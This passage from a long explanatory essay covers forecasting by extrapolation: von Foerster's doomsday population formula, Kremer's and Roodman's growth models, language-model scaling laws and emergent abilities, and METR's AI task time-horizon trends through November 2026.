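| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) | Error of the formula |
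|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −8% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | −11% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −11% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | +13% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | +56% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | +240% |

The formula matched world population fairly well for forty years but was useless after sixty. It gives 45 billion people for November 2022, when the United Nations marked world population reaching eight billion.

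The formula's growth rates went wrong much earlier than its population totals. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) lists average growth of 2.0% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. The formula gives 1.6%, 1.9% and 2.4% for the same decades, so it shows growth accelerating when actual growth had already begun to slow.

Anyone who compared only the totals would have missed this. In 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, an article he lists in *Papers on World Population*. The title was accurate, since there were about 5.0 billion people and the formula gave 4.7 billion. But by then the population had to grow by 2.5% a year to stay on the curve. It had grown faster than the formula in the 1950s and 1960s, and the resulting lead took decades to disappear. Willms notes in *Doomsday,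 Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date.

### What modelling births and deaths adds

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, explains that growth had sped up because better medicine, hygiene and food supplies kept more children alive, not because people had more babies. As fewer children died, parents chose to have fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

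The formula combined births and deaths into a single growth rate, which hid a limit. Falling death rates can speed up growth only until almost nobody dies young. In 1960 there were roughly 35 births a year for every thousand people. At that birth rate, the population could grow by at most about 3.5% a year, even if nobody died. The formula predicted faster growth than that from about 1999, so the population could have stayed on the curve only if birth rates had risen.

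To forecast population, demographers usually divide people by age and sex. They apply a death rate to each age group, move the survivors into the next group, calculate the number of babies from the birth rates of women at each age, and repeat. This works well for a couple of decades because most of the mothers in that period are already alive. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz points out that population forecasts are often wrong, but that some correctly showed falling school attendance and growing numbers of pensioners, and people ignored them.

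The method doesn't predict birth rates, though. Demographers have to supply them, and many early forecasts soon proved too high because demographers had overestimated births. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was closer than many of their projections. At longer range, demographers did better. The United Nations' medium projection from 1958 put the population in 2000 at about 6.3 billion, some 3% too high, while the formula was 13% too high. The UN's demographers didn't know exactly when birth rates would fall, but a wrong guess about family size causes a limited error, whereas the formula's error grows without limit.

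### A warning about birth control

Von Foerster and colleagues wanted to add "some fuel to the heated controversy" over whether governments should limit population growth. They sided with the optimists on food, since technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and they expected this to continue for at least three more. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They proposed a control mechanism, the "peoplo-stat", to hold the population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They mentioned suggestions such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

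The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK. The engineers had correctly named the condition that would end the trend, and it came about mostly without a peoplo-stat. But they were wrong about how hard this would be, because they expected the gap between birth and death rates to keep widening unless somebody deliberately closed it.

*Science* printed several letters in response, including those in Robertson, Bond and colleagues' *Doomsday* (1961). According to IBTimes UK, mathematicians and demographers objected that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply. The engineers replied, and in 1962 they published another article, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

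The distinction in that title is a fair defence of part of their paper. Its subtitle says the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it did over the last two millennia, and *Time*'s "Doomsday in 2026 A.D." reported conditions such as avoiding nuclear war and finding an unlimited food supply. But the paper also says "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". That confidence came from the curve's close fit to past data, which was no evidence that the population would keep growing in the same way.

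### Kremer's explanation

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the same pattern. He assumed that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. Everyone can use an invention at once, so twice as many people produce twice as much useful new technology. He also assumed, following Malthus, that the population grows to the limit that existing technology can support. Under these assumptions, a larger population invents faster, which allows it to grow faster.

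If technology improves at a rate $gp$, where $p$ is the population and $g$ is research productivity per person, the population's growth rate is

$$\frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much output rises when more people work the same land. The model again gives hyperbolic growth, but now with an economic mechanism to explain it. Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to one million BC and found that each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher.

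Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been ahead by 1500, when the Old World and the Americas had just come back into contact. The regions' technological ranking did match their ranking by land area, from the Old World down to Flinders Island, whose last inhabitants had died out. Kremer calculates that this order had a 1 in 120 probability of arising by chance. But five regions are a very small sample, and they differed in more than size. His simple model also predicts only about a sixth of the estimated population density for the Americas.

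Kremer's fuller model also accounts for the end of the acceleration. In the model, technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, so income per person rises. Extra income helps more children survive when people are poor, but people have fewer children once they become rich. Population growth therefore slows without famine or collapse.

Kremer was writing 25 years after population growth peaked, so this explanation was not a forecast, but it helped him interpret data that were still ambiguous. His preferred statistical test found little evidence of a break in 1970, because wars and plagues had often pushed growth further from the trend. He still thought this slowdown was different in kind because rising income had caused it, and later figures support him.

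### Roodman's date of 2047

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces. He preferred output to population because he thought it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His series runs from \$1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to \$73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is an estimated four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of \$400.

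Roodman's model lets growth speed up with the size of the economy and adds random shocks, which he hoped would make infinity avoidable. Starting from 2019, the model still reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in $10^{69}$. This figure applies only within the model, because the chance that the model is wrong is vastly larger. Roodman notes that his ranges leave out uncertainty about the model's structure.

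He also tested the model on the past by fitting it to earlier data and simulating the next step. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution broke from the earlier trend. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

That last result resembles the warning sign in the population data. Roodman also draws a smooth curve through the series, which reaches \$500 trillion ten years before 2047 and \$30.7 quadrillion one year before. Those two points imply growth of about 6.4% a year in 2019, but output had doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7% a year. The curve was therefore close to the right total in 2019 but rising much too fast. As Roodman points out, earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so this one doesn't prove that the trend has failed.

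He takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate beyond some point, as Newton's physics does near the speed of light. New inventions take time to spread, and that delay is enough to keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed. He concludes that the long-run economy is probably unstable and that the range of believable futures is wide.

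### Whether AI could restore the feedback

In Kremer's account, the feedback loop ended when extra output stopped producing extra people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could restore it. Richer societies would run more AI systems that do research, and the resulting discoveries would make those societies richer still, without requiring more children. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion, partly because computers' basic operations are about a million times faster than the brain's.

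One of Kremer's more general equations shows what this would require. With $R$ researchers and a level of technology $A$, technology improves at the rate

$$g\,\frac{R^{\psi}}{A^{1-\phi}}.$$

The exponent $\psi$ measures how much extra researchers add. If $\phi$ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder, so progress slows down when the number of researchers is fixed. If society instead spends a constant share of its output on AI researchers at a constant price, $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, and progress speeds up if $\psi + \phi$ is greater than 1. Kremer's rough values are 6/5 for $\psi$ and 2/5 for $\phi$, which add up to 1.6. He derived them from the history of human research and the Malthusian model, so they are weak evidence about machines, but they show that progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find.

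The best argument against an explosion also comes from standard growth theory. Roodman explains that in Robert Solow's model, labour and technology grow at fixed rates that don't depend on output. Any such input can hold back the whole economy if it is important enough. AI that did most research would therefore not be enough to cause an explosion if progress still depended on something that money couldn't quickly expand, such as human workers or natural resources. Technology may also have a ceiling, which Kremer's model leaves out.

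In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, asked how far to trust the long-run curve. He reports that Roodman's model gives an even chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, while standard extrapolations give about 3% or less. Both extend a measured trend, but the standard forecast assumes that the modern pattern of steady growth will last, while Roodman's model assumes that the older pattern of acceleration will return. The data aren't enough to choose between them without evidence about whether AI can do the work that a growing population used to do.

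## Language models: predictable training error, less predictable abilities

Whether AI could do the research that a growing population used to do depends on its abilities, and much of the evidence about those comes from language models. A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers split the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Since 2020 researchers have forecast fairly accurately how well larger models will predict the next token, but they have had less success forecasting what those models will be able to do.

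### How a scaling law works

Researchers calculate a model's training error, or *loss*, from the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of a half gives a loss of 0.69, a tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. Researchers report the average loss over a large body of text.

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula linking this loss to the model's size, data and computing power. The best-known early example is in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which covered models ranging from 768 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, as long as data and training time weren't the limit. Using ten times the computing power, optimally allocated, cut it by about 11%. Some of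 these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and put the flattening into the formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

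- $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens.
- $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having a model of limited size. It shrinks as the model grows.
- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training for a limited time on limited data.

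DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99, so most of the avoidable loss (the 0.25) came from too little data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens takes about the same computing power to train, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test they tried.

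Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the computing power to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about the same factor. They disagreed partly because Kaplan and colleagues had kept a technical setting the same for short and long training runs, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Kaplan and colleagues were right that scale would keep lowering the loss, but developers who followed their advice built models that were too large for the amount of data used to train them.

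According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the 2022 Hoffmann formula describes the original runs well, but its forecasts get worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted runs and the forecast run increases. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to training runs that used little computing power and forecast 112 runs that used more. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%, compared with about 2.3% for the Hoffmann formula.

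A small error in the loss, such as 2.3%, can apparently correspond to a noticeable difference in ability. The formula's losses for Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 2.8%, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Losses measured on different texts aren't strictly comparable, however.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test of a scaling law on a commercial model. OpenAI's researchers forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which they had excluded from the training data. They fitted the formula $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $L$ is loss and $C$ is computing power, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using its early results. In the report's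 graph, GPT-4's actual loss falls almost exactly on the fitted line.

The researchers also forecast an ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and the *pass rate* is the share of a model's attempts that work. The researchers extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, using

$$-\,\text{average of } \log(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha C^{-k}.$$

OpenAI recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. It had set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and according to the report, most of the others were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

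The 15 missing problems matter more than the prediction error on the easy ones. If a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero, and because the logarithm of zero is undefined, there is nothing to extrapolate. The method therefore works best on tasks that small models can already do occasionally, but someone worried about a new ability wants to know about tasks that small models can't do at all.

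OpenAI also gives an example where extrapolation would have led to the wrong prediction. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, even if it turned out badly. Earlier models had got worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better, which nothing in the earlier scores had suggested.

The report includes no forecasts of GPT-4's exam results, and the improvement over its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was uneven. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. On two American school mathematics contests, each marked out of 150, GPT-4 scored 60 on one, up from GPT-3.5's 30, and 30 on the other, down from 36.

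### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

A year before GPT-4, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that we should expect this combination. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which Anthropic published, argues that a large model's loss is highly predictable and loosely tracks its usefulness across many tasks, but that nobody can predict its specific abilities ahead of time.

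GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers improved abruptly with size. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Google's programming models improved very little as they grew about a hundredfold, but the share of their programs that solved a given problem then rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size.

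Such a jump can happen while the loss falls smoothly because any one task is a tiny part of all text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 80%. The loss on those tokens falls by $\ln 80 \approx 4.4$, but this lowers the average loss over all tokens by only 0.0000044, which is too small to see on a graph.

Ganguli and colleagues compare this with daily weather and seasonal averages, which makes the same point as Kurzweil's gas analogy. However, engineers working with a gas usually want to know its pressure, while people who use a language model care about whether it can do a particular task and hardly ever about its average loss.

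People can also ask a language model anything, so its developers don't have a complete list of abilities to test, and they can't use scaling laws to forecast scores on tests nobody has thought of. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found they could get it to discuss any subject.

Ganguli and colleagues also think that predictable improvements in loss encourage companies to build models with unpredictable abilities. A scaling law makes a large training run a safer investment because a company can estimate how much the loss will fall before paying for the run. As with Moore's law, investors' belief in a forecast can help keep the trend going.

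### Did the scoring rule create the jumps?

Researchers argued about abilities that appear suddenly mostly between 2022 and 2024, using models that are now several generations old. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed dozens of examples, including arithmetic, answering questions in Persian and benefiting from instructions to reason step by step.

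A flat trend can mislead experts. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given only one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the problem, and proposed a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, a larger model without the suggested changes, and it did better than chance.

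*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of the jumps to the way researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option.

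Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. The table shows four models that improve by equal steps.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
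| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The first two columns change steadily, but the last stays near zero and then jumps from about 0.11 to 0.60 in the final step. On a test with a hundred questions, the weakest model would probably score zero and seem unable to do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they still required the whole answer to be correct but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

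This explains how a model can seem to acquire a skill suddenly when it has been improving all along. It also gives forecasters a reason to measure partial progress. But users need the whole answer to be right, since one wrong digit makes a sum wrong and one wrong token can stop a program from running. For them, the jump from 0.11 to 0.60 is real, even if accuracy on individual tokens improved gradually.

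That jump is also harder to forecast than the smooth column suggests. If a forecaster expects a per-token accuracy of 0.93 and the true value is 0.95, the forecast for the whole answer is 0.48 instead of 0.60, so an error of two percentage points grows to almost twelve. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that real mistakes aren't independent. If mistakes tend to cluster in the same answers, more answers will be entirely right than $p^{10}$ implies.

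Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the argument. They accepted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, and they found that the loss on six of the emergent tasks was already improving while the scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that this didn't let them predict when the scores would rise. They also thought the lack of partial credit didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that a smoother score also removed the jumps on multiple-choice tasks for Google's LaMDA model.

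But a smoother score doesn't make the original one easy to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the probability that models place on wrong options. A model that gives the right option a 40% probability answers correctly if the three wrong options get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets 45%. A forecaster who knows only that the right option will get 40% can't tell whether the model will answer correctly.

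Some jumps in ability may not depend on how models are scored. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists didn't think the work by Schaeffer and colleagues had fully explained away emergence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of strict scores but still finds abrupt changes in small models using continuous measures. Strict scoring therefore probably explains many of the reported jumps, but we can't assume that every ability improves smoothly.

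### Forecasts of test scores since 2025

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) collected existing results on whether a model's loss predicts its test scores. The scores closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic. It fits accuracy directly to computing power, without using the loss, and finds predictable improvement on several popular tests. The studies are easier to reconcile if we consider how much the models being compared differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that loss tracks ability well as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model's size or design changes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of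 LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that without that restriction, models with almost identical losses can differ substantially on tasks. Further training after the main run can also produce large differences between models that used similar computing power, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

With a fixed recipe, forecasts of an average score can be very good. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) forecasts a combined score called CORE in three stages:

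1. For each of 17 tasks, fit a scaling law that links computing power to the loss on the correct answers.
2. Convert each task's loss into an accuracy.
3. Average the accuracies and scale the result to estimate the full CORE score.

The forecast for a model left out of the fitting was 0.3837, and its actual score was 0.3865. Averaging helps here because a forecast that is too high on one task can cancel out one that is too low on another.

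*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tests forecasts of accuracy on 66 individual tasks. Standard S-shaped scaling laws were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, while a neural network trained to extrapolate from the earlier scores of many models was off by 1.99. Accuracy rose steadily with scale on some tasks, levelled off on some and fell on others, so no single formula fitted them all. The network doesn't explain why a task follows a particular pattern, so it gives little warning of when its forecasts might fail.

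Forecasts also become less accurate as the gap in computing power widens between the models used to fit the trend and the model being forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) forecast how often models would solve problems, using only models trained with less computing power. On the test it examined, forecasts were useful when the fitted models included some within about a factor of 100 of the target's computing power. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted numbers became unreliable. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast spanned a factor of about 1,000, but only for problems that small models could sometimes solve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to avoid this limit by giving small models hints, so that they score above zero, and then estimating how larger models would do without hints.

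All these forecasts predict a model's score from the amount of computing power used to train it. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) instead predicted scores for a given date. They used release dates to predict ratings based on people's preferences between models, then used those ratings to predict test scores. In February 2025 they forecast that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They warned that this might be too low because they hadn't allowed for models spending more computing time on each problem.

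The forecast of 87% was slightly too high. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was among the best results at the time. An error of six points over almost a year is respectable. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems and found that at least 59% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole set, so an agent would have needed to pass some of the faulty tests to reach 87%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The trend in scores therefore did not reflect programming ability alone.

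### Reinforcement learning and computing time at use

The laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann describe learning from existing text. Developers now also spend a great deal of computing power on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate $R$ to an S-curve:

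$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it improves. The researchers ran most of their experiments for up to 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip), and their largest run used about six times as much. Curves fitted to only the early part of training closely matched the final results.

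*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether such forecasts carry over to other subjects. It fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of training, then continued to step 350, which took nearly twice the computing power. One formula levels off, and the other keeps rising by the same amount each time computing power doubles. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, but after that the formula that keeps rising increasingly overestimated the scores. S-curves are hard to identify from their early part for the same reason. The forecasts held for the kind of mathematics the models had practised but were less dependable for programming and planning. They also extrapolated much less far than the GPT-4 forecast, which covered a thousandfold increase in computing power.

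Reinforcement learning may be less regular than training on existing text because the model produces its own training data, which change as it improves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary learning environments. It concerns reinforcement learning in general, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

A model's score also depends on how much computing power its user spends. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Whether the same model "can" solve the problem therefore depends on how many attempts the user can run and whether the user can tell which one worked. The 2025 study of pass rates allowed for this by forecasting success with repeated attempts as well as with one.

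*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) uses a small sample of answers to forecast the benefit of generating more. A separate program gives each answer a quality score, called a reward. The method uses only the highest rewards, assumes that they follow the upper end of a bell curve, and calculates the highest reward to expect from a larger number of answers. For a bell curve, the highest of 10 rewards is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 is 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2. Each tenfold increase in the number of answers therefore raises the expected highest reward by less. The method forecasts only the reward, and an answer with a high reward can still be wrong.

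### Which level was forecastable

Loss was the easiest measure to forecast, and OpenAI extrapolated it across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power. Average test scores could be forecast to within a few percentage points, but over smaller increases in computing power and mainly when developers kept the same data and methods. Forecasts for individual tasks were much less reliable, especially for tasks that small models couldn't do at all. Nobody had a method for forecasting abilities that no test measured.

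OpenAI's researchers could forecast GPT-4's loss without knowing what it would learn, which fits the earlier answer to Popper. But their forecast was for a given amount of computing power and included no date. To predict when a model will reach a given loss, a forecaster also has to predict budgets, chip prices and improvements in training methods. Cotra's forecast got the last of these wrong.

The difference in predictability between loss and abilities also matters for safety. A developer who knows in advance that the next model will have a 3% lower loss has good reason to expect it to be more capable, and so to prepare for dangerous abilities, but still has to test the finished model to find out which ones it has. Tests of whole tasks, such as those behind METR's time horizon, are closer than loss to what users and regulators want to know.

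## The length of tasks AI can do: one record, several futures

The most widely used measure of whole-task ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters have since used this record to argue both that AI will handle year-long projects by the end of 2027 and that its progress has begun to slow.

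A two-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

### How METR gets from timed tasks to a trend

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take more than a working day.
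2. It pays experienced professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable time, it relies on estimates.
3. Each model attempts each task six times.
4. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that converts the human time for a task into the model's chance of success.
5. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons, plotted against their release dates.

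If a task takes a person time $t$ and the model's horizon is $h$, the curve in step 4 gives a chance of success of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The chance of success is one half when $t$ equals $h$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. According to the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR first measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8, so GPT-5 has roughly a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task on this curve.

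The success rate behind "half the time" also varies a lot between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The record up to November 2026

In January METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The table gives some of the results.

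| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The new tasks changed the estimates for the same models. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% for this version of GPT-4. Because estimates rose for recent models and fell for older ones, the trend since 2023 became steeper, with the horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

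In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, lowering its figures for recent models by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR had nearly run out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, it needs many tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

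METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

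### One more year at three speeds

If a model has a horizon of $h_0$ and horizons double every $T$ days, the trend line gives a horizon $\tau$ days later of

$$h_0 \times 2^{\tau/T}.$$

The next table starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. Its last column shows when the trend would reach 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work.

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon in February 2027 | One month of work |
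|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | All leading models since 2019 | 43 hours | February 2028 |
| 4 months | A common round figure for recent growth | 96 hours | May 2027 |
| 88.6 days | Leading models since 2024 | 209 hours | January 2027 |

The choice of starting year therefore changes the one-year forecast about fivefold, from roughly one week of work to five weeks, and shifts the date for a month-long horizon by 13 months. An error in the starting horizon matters less. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were six hours instead of 12, every date would be one doubling time later, which is three months at the fastest rate and six and a half at the slowest.

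There is a case for each rate. The full series covers more models, but it begins with GPT-2, years before developers trained models to reason through problems, so it may average over two different processes. The series since 2024 reflects current methods but is very short. METR gives no error range for the rate since 2024, and even for the longer trend since 2023, the range for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, with only two years of data, error in the estimated rate accounts for most of the uncertainty in a forecast for any date after early 2028.

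The slow rate has been the least accurate so far. Early in 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that the software forecasts she had made a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, puts current growth at about tenfold a year and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company can expand a small part of its budget very quickly, but not a part that already dominates it. The fast trend therefore depends on reinforcement learning's share of spending, which outsiders could check if companies published how they divide their computing power.

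### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, so by this fit the slowdown had already begun.

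The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured these errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. On a logarithmic scale, a 20% error counts equally for a one-minute horizon and a three-hour one. In squared minutes, nearly all the error comes from the few longest horizons. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable number. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they meant to offer a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

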